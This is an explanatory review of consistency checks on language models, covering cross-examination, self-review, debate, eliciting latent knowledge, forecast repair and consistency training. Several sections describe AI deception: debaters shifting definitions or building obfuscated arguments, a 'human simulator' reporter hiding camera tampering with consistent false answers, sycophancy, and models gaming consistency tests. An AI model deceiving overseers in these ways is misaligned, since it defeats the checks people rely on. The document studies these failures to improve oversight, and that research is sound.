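Cohen and colleagues conclude that follow-up questions are important, but they compare one examination without follow-ups to the majority verdict of three examinations with them. A single examination with follow-ups found no more false claims than one without, and the claims it flagged were only slightly more likely to be false. Most of the improvement came from running three examinations. These results are weak evidence that adapting the questions to the answers helps, though current models may ask better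 follow-up questions than GPT-3 did.

The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had usually given other wrong answers that supported it. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. Under questioning, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each, but the examinee's answers were consistent with each other because both are true of a cube.

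### When a model marks its own work

A simpler check is to ask a model to judge its own earlier answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false, it said false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves this way.

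A model that approved everything would pass a naive version of the test. So for some tasks, Li and colleagues also asked the model for deliberately wrong answers, which it should later reject. For others, they had it choose between two options shown in random order. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

GPT-4's answers were consistent with one another 76% of the time on average. The rate was 95% on general knowledge questions but only 52%, barely better than chance, on a task that involved writing in character.

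As with other consistency checks, a disagreement doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong.

### The consistency dilemma

Many AI systems now depend on reviewing their own work. A coding agent, for instance, may edit a program and then check the edit for mistakes. If the model applies one standard when writing and another when reviewing, its review is hard to interpret, so a more consistent model seems preferable.

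In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this assumption on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, across 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, the model lists properties of an example, then judges whether the example has them.

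Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, so the researchers adjusted the scores for chance:

adjusted score = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that agrees with itself on 75% of yes-or-no tests, where chance agreement is 50%, scores 0.5.

They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes from a collection that doctors had validated. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. A score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This creates a dilemma, because consistency also makes a model easier to use in a system that reviews its own work.

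A model may miss its own mistake because it relies on the same faulty idea both when it writes an answer and when it reviews it. If it has learned an incomplete list of symptoms that need urgent care, it may leave one out of its advice and then fail to notice the omission on review.

The evidence for a general dilemma is limited. The pattern holds across models, but the study tested only ten. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, so the score can't be used to tell which answers to distrust. The study was also observational, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes.

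Much of the association came from one test, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe this as testing whether the model will endorse such an answer, so a high score may partly reflect a tolerance for incomplete reasoning, which is also common in the medical mistakes. They acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes.

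In the forecasting tests, by contrast, more coherent models were usually more accurate. Those forecasts had to be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. Here, a model only had to agree with its own judgment, which it can do by applying the same wrong idea each time.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know what comes next

Cross-examination is also part of a proposal for supervising AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

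When researchers tried debate with people, the dishonest debater could often escape by changing what a word meant. For example, the debater might claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. Both counts seem right if each range includes 5, but then the total counts 5 twice. If the opponent points this out, the debater can say that the upper range doesn't include 5. If the opponent then challenges the count for the upper range, the debater can say that the range does include 5.

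Cross-examination prevents a debater from changing definitions when convenient by letting the opponent question a copy of that debater from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument continued, so it can't choose a definition to suit it.

In this example, the honest debater asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the answer is yes, the honest debater can show that the two ranges overlap. If the answer is no, the honest debater can show that 7 is the only prime in the upper range. If copies give different answers, the judge can see the contradiction.

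Questioning can also cause false alarms. A dishonest debater might ask a question so obscure that two copies of an honest opponent answer it differently.

### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can sometimes defend a false argument without changing its answers. An obfuscated argument, for example, contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

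Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two different large primes. A quick test can prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root of the 600-digit number and claims that no prime up to X divides the number, and that no prime between X and the square root does either. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but with a suitable X, neither debater knows which. A debater who could always tell which was false could find the factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

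Cross-examining copies of the dishonest debater doesn't reveal the flaw, because they can all make the same two claims. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say that about a sound argument too. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

In this case, the honest debater could probably persuade the judge by explaining the quick test. But the researchers who tried debate with human players thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and these arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

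Questioning a copy of the model about the conclusion may still help when nobody can find the faulty step. For example, an inventor might present a complicated design for a machine that produces endless energy. If a copy of the inventor that hasn't seen the design agrees that such machines are impossible, the judge has a contradiction. This works only if the copy states the general principle honestly.

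Other researchers have proposed a debate procedure that they believe avoids obfuscated arguments, but it works only if small changes in the probabilities used in the reasoning don't change the answer much.

### Is a lie harder to keep consistent?

A lying witness has to invent answers that fit both the earlier lies and whatever the questioner knows, while an honest witness can answer every question from the same set of facts. If this is also true of AI systems, long questioning should favour honest ones.

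Fluri and colleagues attribute GPT-4's contradictions to faulty knowledge and reasoning rather than hidden goals. They expect the rarer contradictions of more capable models to be stronger evidence of lying, because fewer of them will be honest mistakes.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a model lies in one interview out of 100. If it contradicts itself in 20% of honest interviews and 40% of dishonest ones, only about 2% of the interviews with contradictions involve a lie. If a better model lies equally often but contradicts itself in 0.1% of honest interviews and 10% of dishonest ones, that figure rises to about 50%. But questioning then exposes only 10% of the dishonest interviews instead of 40%.

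Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT produce wrong answers on purpose and then questioned it about them. The majority verdict rejected between 87% and 99% of these false claims, depending on the question set. But some claims were absurd, such as one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica, and the prompt told ChatGPT only to answer questions about its claim, not to defend it. The result is therefore little evidence that questioning would expose a model that is trying to maintain a lie.

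### The human simulator

A model could also mislead people without inventing a story. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Another program uses these predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine on screen when it isn't. The prediction system may have information about the tampering, and the problem is how to get that information out of it.

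One approach is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers people's questions. If the system guards a diamond, for example, people could train the reporter on situations where they can tell whether the diamond is safe. A reporter that translates what the system has worked out into ordinary language would answer all these questions correctly. But so would a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the camera footage and gives that answer.

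The two reporters give different answers only when the footage fools people. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the human simulator answers that the diamond is there, that nobody took it and that the camera is working. These answers agree with one another and with the footage. Questioning separate copies doesn't help, because each copy simulates the same person looking at the same footage.

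Asking a model for more detail may not expose invented answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal for training a reporter, a model that answers questions about what a prediction system knows. The proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction system's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed to pick one possible world that fits the observations, then answers as if that world were real. If camera footage doesn't show who visited a vault overnight, the reporter could pick a world in which a guard came at two o'clock and describe the visit in detail. Copies of the reporter that start from the same state would pick the same world, so their invented details would match.

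The human simulator thought experiment shows that staying consistent can be easy for a system that gives false answers, because it can take them from a coherent picture that people already believe. It doesn't show that real models will deceive people this way. To expose such a system, a checker needs information from outside its answers, for instance by opening the vault. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes patterns in a model's internal activity that could also provide this information, because they point to the truth even when the model's answers are false.

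## What happens when outputs are made consistent

Once a check has found a contradiction, it is easy to change the answers so that they agree. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The simplest repair is to lower both forecasts to 50%. They then pass the negation check, but they may not be any closer to the truth.

The repaired forecasts are slightly more accurate as a pair. Whether or not the event happens, one of the original forecasts is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, so their squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. After the repair, both are off by 0.5, and the total is 0.50. But if the event happens, the repair makes the forecast for the event worse, raising its squared error from 0.16 to 0.25, which matters to anyone who needed only that forecast.

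The improvement in the total is guaranteed. This kind of repair, called projection, replaces the original forecasts p with the nearest consistent forecasts q, meaning those with the smallest sum of squared changes. Let y stand for the outcomes, counted as 1 or 0. For any rule that only adds or compares forecasts, a standard result in geometry gives

Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)² ≥ Σ(qᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the sum of the squared changes, which here is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This result requires real outcomes to obey the rule, and they always do, because an event either happens or doesn't. The result doesn't cover the conditional rule, which multiplies forecasts.

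Choosing which forecast to change can matter much more than making the pair consistent. The table shows the total squared error for the original forecasts and three possible repairs.

| Forecast for the event | Forecast for its negation | Total if the event happens | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

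Changing only the second forecast, to 40%, has a lower expected error than splitting the difference if the event's true chance is above 55%. We can't tell from the two forecasts alone whether the chance is that high.

### Fixing one rule at a time

In 2023, researchers running the early forecasting tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tried to make the models more consistent by changing the prompt. For negation, they told the model to write the opposite question first and then answer both questions together. The model would then be working on the same pair of questions whether it was asked about an event or its negation. The table shows how often strong violations occurred with the original and new prompts.

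| Rule | Tests | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, negation prompt | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The prompt worked for negation, but GPT-4 got worse on the other two rules, with five more failures on each. Those increases are small and could be due to chance, and GPT-3.5 improved on Bayes' rule. The researchers treated the results as a small piece of evidence that fixing one kind of inconsistency doesn't necessarily fix others.

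A second prompt, meant to reduce paraphrase violations, told the model to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version. Strong violations instead rose from 30.8% to 37.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 12.5% to 14.4% for GPT-4, partly because the models did not always rewrite paraphrases into the same standard form.

Paleka and colleagues tried changing the forecasts instead of the prompt. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates others related to it by a rule, and asks an ordinary forecaster to give a probability for each. It then calculates the prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit. Those prices obey the rule, and ArbitrageForecaster returns the price for the original question as its forecast.

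ArbitrageForecaster's own forecasts can still contradict each other. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. For the original question, ArbitrageForecaster compares the first two figures and answers about 55%. For the first paraphrase, it compares the second and third and answers about 65%, so its two answers are still ten points apart.

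Repeating the procedure on its own output helps, but each round with a rule about pairs doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds can take 16 forecasts to answer one question. Because the procedure needs so many forecasts, Paleka and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini and three of their ten rules. Violations of the negation rule fell the most, followed by those of the paraphrase rule and then the expected evidence rule. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together also worked, and neither correction undid the other.

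But the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with rules that the procedure had not used. The guaranteed improvement described above does not apply here, because it holds for a whole set of forecasts and ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each set.

### Using the reasons behind each forecast

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) argue that a repair should consider why the forecaster gave each answer. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event can't happen without the first, so the forecasts are inconsistent, and projection would change both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the repair makes it wrong.

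One forecast might rest on how the party picks its candidates, and the other on the economy and the latest polls. A model that reads the reasons behind both could judge which evidence is stronger, or combine the evidence into a better estimate than either forecast.

Their method has three steps. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related ones: the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. Together with the original, these form a cluster of about seven questions on average. GPT-5.1 then searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. Finally, a smaller open model from the Qwen family reads the whole cluster, including the reasons, and produces a new forecast for each question. The researchers ask it for "yes" or "no" and calculate the forecast from the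 probability it assigns to each word.

Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model to reduce the Brier score, violations of the rules, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, giving the three about equal weight. Only the original questions counted towards the Brier score, because the generated ones had no recorded outcomes. The researchers then tested the model on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, after the model's release.

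The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The table compares the full method with simpler repairs and with versions that omit part of it. "Adding up" covers negation and sets of alternatives, and "ordering" covers chains of events. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Adding-up violations | Ordering violations |
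|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |
| No reasons | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

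Removing the reasons reduced the improvement in accuracy from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as projection achieved, although the forecasts stayed nearly as consistent. Removing the penalty for violations made the forecasts much less consistent, but the small difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated answers to the same question also made no clear difference to accuracy.

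Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore seems to come from training a second model to weigh the reasons, rather than from removing contradictions. Even the full method's advantage in accuracy over averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, 9.3% against 6.6%, could be due to chance, although the full method was clearly more consistent. The experiment does show that forecasts can become far more consistent without losing accuracy.

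GPT-5.1's own attempts at the repair support the same conclusion. When the researchers gave it the cluster, the original probabilities and the rules, without the reasons, its new forecasts were perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. When they gave it the reasons but no explicit list of rules, its forecasts were 5.8% more accurate, but ordering violations fell by only 2%.

GPT-5.1 was worse at the opposite questions than at the originals, with Brier scores of 0.176 and 0.152 (lower is better). This may be why splitting the difference works poorly, since moving both forecasts equally will often pull the better one towards the worse one. The full method's repair improved the scores to 0.141 and 0.138.

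Someone has to specify how the questions are related, and the method handles only three kinds of relationship. Yuan and colleagues measured consistency with the same kinds of rule they had used in training. The questions were new, but the results don't show whether the forecasts would also do better on conditional probabilities.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can also try to make a model consistent in the first place. One way is to train it to be accurate. The true probabilities are consistent with one another, so a forecaster that matched them all would be consistent too. If every forecast is within five percentage points of the true probability, the forecasts for an event and its negation will add up to between 90% and 110%.

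Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions that another model had written from news articles. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The model had to name an outcome, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give the probability q that it was right. Part of its reward depended on whether the answer was right, and part on this score:

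- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

A wrong answer given with 85% confidence scores about −0.72, and one given with 30% confidence scores −0.09. On one question about which country would face a new American tariff, the model named the wrong country both early and late in training, but its confidence dropped by about 55 percentage points.

Chandak and colleagues report large improvements on the consistency tests that Paleka and colleagues designed for long-range forecasts, although the reward did not depend on whether answers agreed with one another. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the version without a penalty for violations was also considerably more consistent than the original forecasts.

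This approach needs questions with known outcomes, which are scarce where consistency checks are most useful. Chandak and colleagues could train on events up to April 2025, but the answers to questions about 2040, for example, are not yet known.

### Training for consistency

Developers can train a model to be consistent without knowing any outcomes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, that developers should do this much more. Most training scores each answer separately, which they think leaves some faults in place. One such fault is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the opinion a user has expressed. Each reply can look reasonable alone, so finding the fault requires comparing replies to users with different opinions.

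They propose scoring groups of answers with a function φ, which could be 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they aren't. One way to use it is to add it to the ordinary training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ × (average value of φ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L measures how well the model does on its ordinary training, and λ is the weight given to consistency. Yuan and colleagues' penalty is an example of this approach. A stricter alternative is to allow only versions of the model that satisfy the rule. A developer could also find the consistent answers closest to the model's current ones and train the model towards them. This is like projection, but it changes the model rather than its output.

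Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers are consistent is usually easier than writing consistent answers. They also warn against training for consistency alone, since a model could learn to avoid contradictions by giving cautious, unhelpful answers. They include the ordinary objective L to prevent this.

Andrews suggests using the arbitrage profit from a whole set of answers as a more exact penalty for forecasts. Unlike a short list of rules, this penalty catches every contradiction among those answers. He proposes similar penalties for inconsistent purchases and investments, but warns that none of these penalties should be the only training objective.

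For example, the forecasts of 60% and 60% have an arbitrage profit of 0.1, which falls to zero whether the model changes them to 50% and 50%, 90% and 10%, or 0% and 100%. The penalty pushes the model to remove the contradiction but doesn't favor the right answer over other consistent ones.

Andrews hasn't tested these penalties in training. He cites earlier studies in which other kinds of training made probabilities more coherent, including one by Betz and Richardson (2023) on language models trained with artificial data. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, he and Sarkar argue that the arbitrage profit has a practical advantage in training because it is calculated exactly, while the scores developers often get from a second model can be noisy. They also think training could encourage models to consider related questions before answering, since asking all the questions in one query removed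 nearly all the incoherence.

Training a model to give consistent answers could also strengthen its faults. Pres and colleagues cite a study by Africa and Mani (2026), which found that consistency training could increase sycophancy in models built to study such problems. This is possibly because, if a model's usual answer is bad, making its other answers match will spread the fault.

### When the test becomes the target

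A measure often becomes less informative once people try to improve it directly, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency. In their tests, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, perhaps because a good understanding of the world helps with both. A model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to pass them without that understanding.

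Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions in two wordings each. The model gets 70 right in both wordings, 20 right in only one, and 10 wrong in both, giving the same wrong answer to each wording. Comparing the answers reveals 20 of the 30 questions with a mistake. Now suppose the developer trains the model to give the same answer to both wordings, and on those 20 questions it settles on the right answer 12 times and the wrong one 8 times. Its accuracy rises from 80% of answers to 82%. But it now gives the same wrong answer to both wordings of 18 questions, so comparing the answers no longer reveals any mistakes.

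Repairing the output causes a similar problem. A user can tell that something is wrong with forecasts of 60% and 60%, but if shown only the repaired forecasts, 50% and 50%, might reasonably take them for an honest statement of uncertainty. A system that repairs its forecasts should therefore keep the originals and report how far it moved them.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that consistency can be misleading after a repair. The two methods that removed every violation would rank first on consistency, but both were among the three with the least improvement in accuracy, and one of them made accuracy worse.

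One defence is to keep some rules out of training and use them only for testing. The early experiments offer some support for this. The prompts and ArbitrageForecaster made models more consistent on particular rules without reliably improving consistency on others, so a tester who checked the other rules would have seen that the model was still inconsistent. Pres and colleagues think training on a few rules might produce general consistency, just as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones, but the same experiments are evidence against this.

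If they are right, the defence is weaker, because a model that learned to be consistent in general would also satisfy the rules kept out of training, even if it had not become more accurate.

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing several rules at random for each question, mainly to reduce the computation needed to train on many rules. A model that always answers 50% would then fail whenever the draw included a conditional rule. They also suggest having a second model write checks that the first is likely to fail. In a similar proposal by Andrews, the second model uses the results of earlier checks to choose new problems. Neither paper tests these proposals. The closest evidence comes from the chess experiments, where the targeted search succeeded in finding faults, but in a finished engine rather than one being trained to avoid them.

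Harder checks make gaps in the rules more difficult to exploit, but they can't expose false beliefs that are consistent with one another. A forecaster that treats unrelated events as independent coin tosses would pass however cleverly the second model chose its questions. A developer who trains a model for consistency therefore needs to measure again how often its consistent answers are right, using questions with known answers. The 2024 correlations came from models that, as far as is publicly known, weren't trained on these rules, and they may not hold for models that were.
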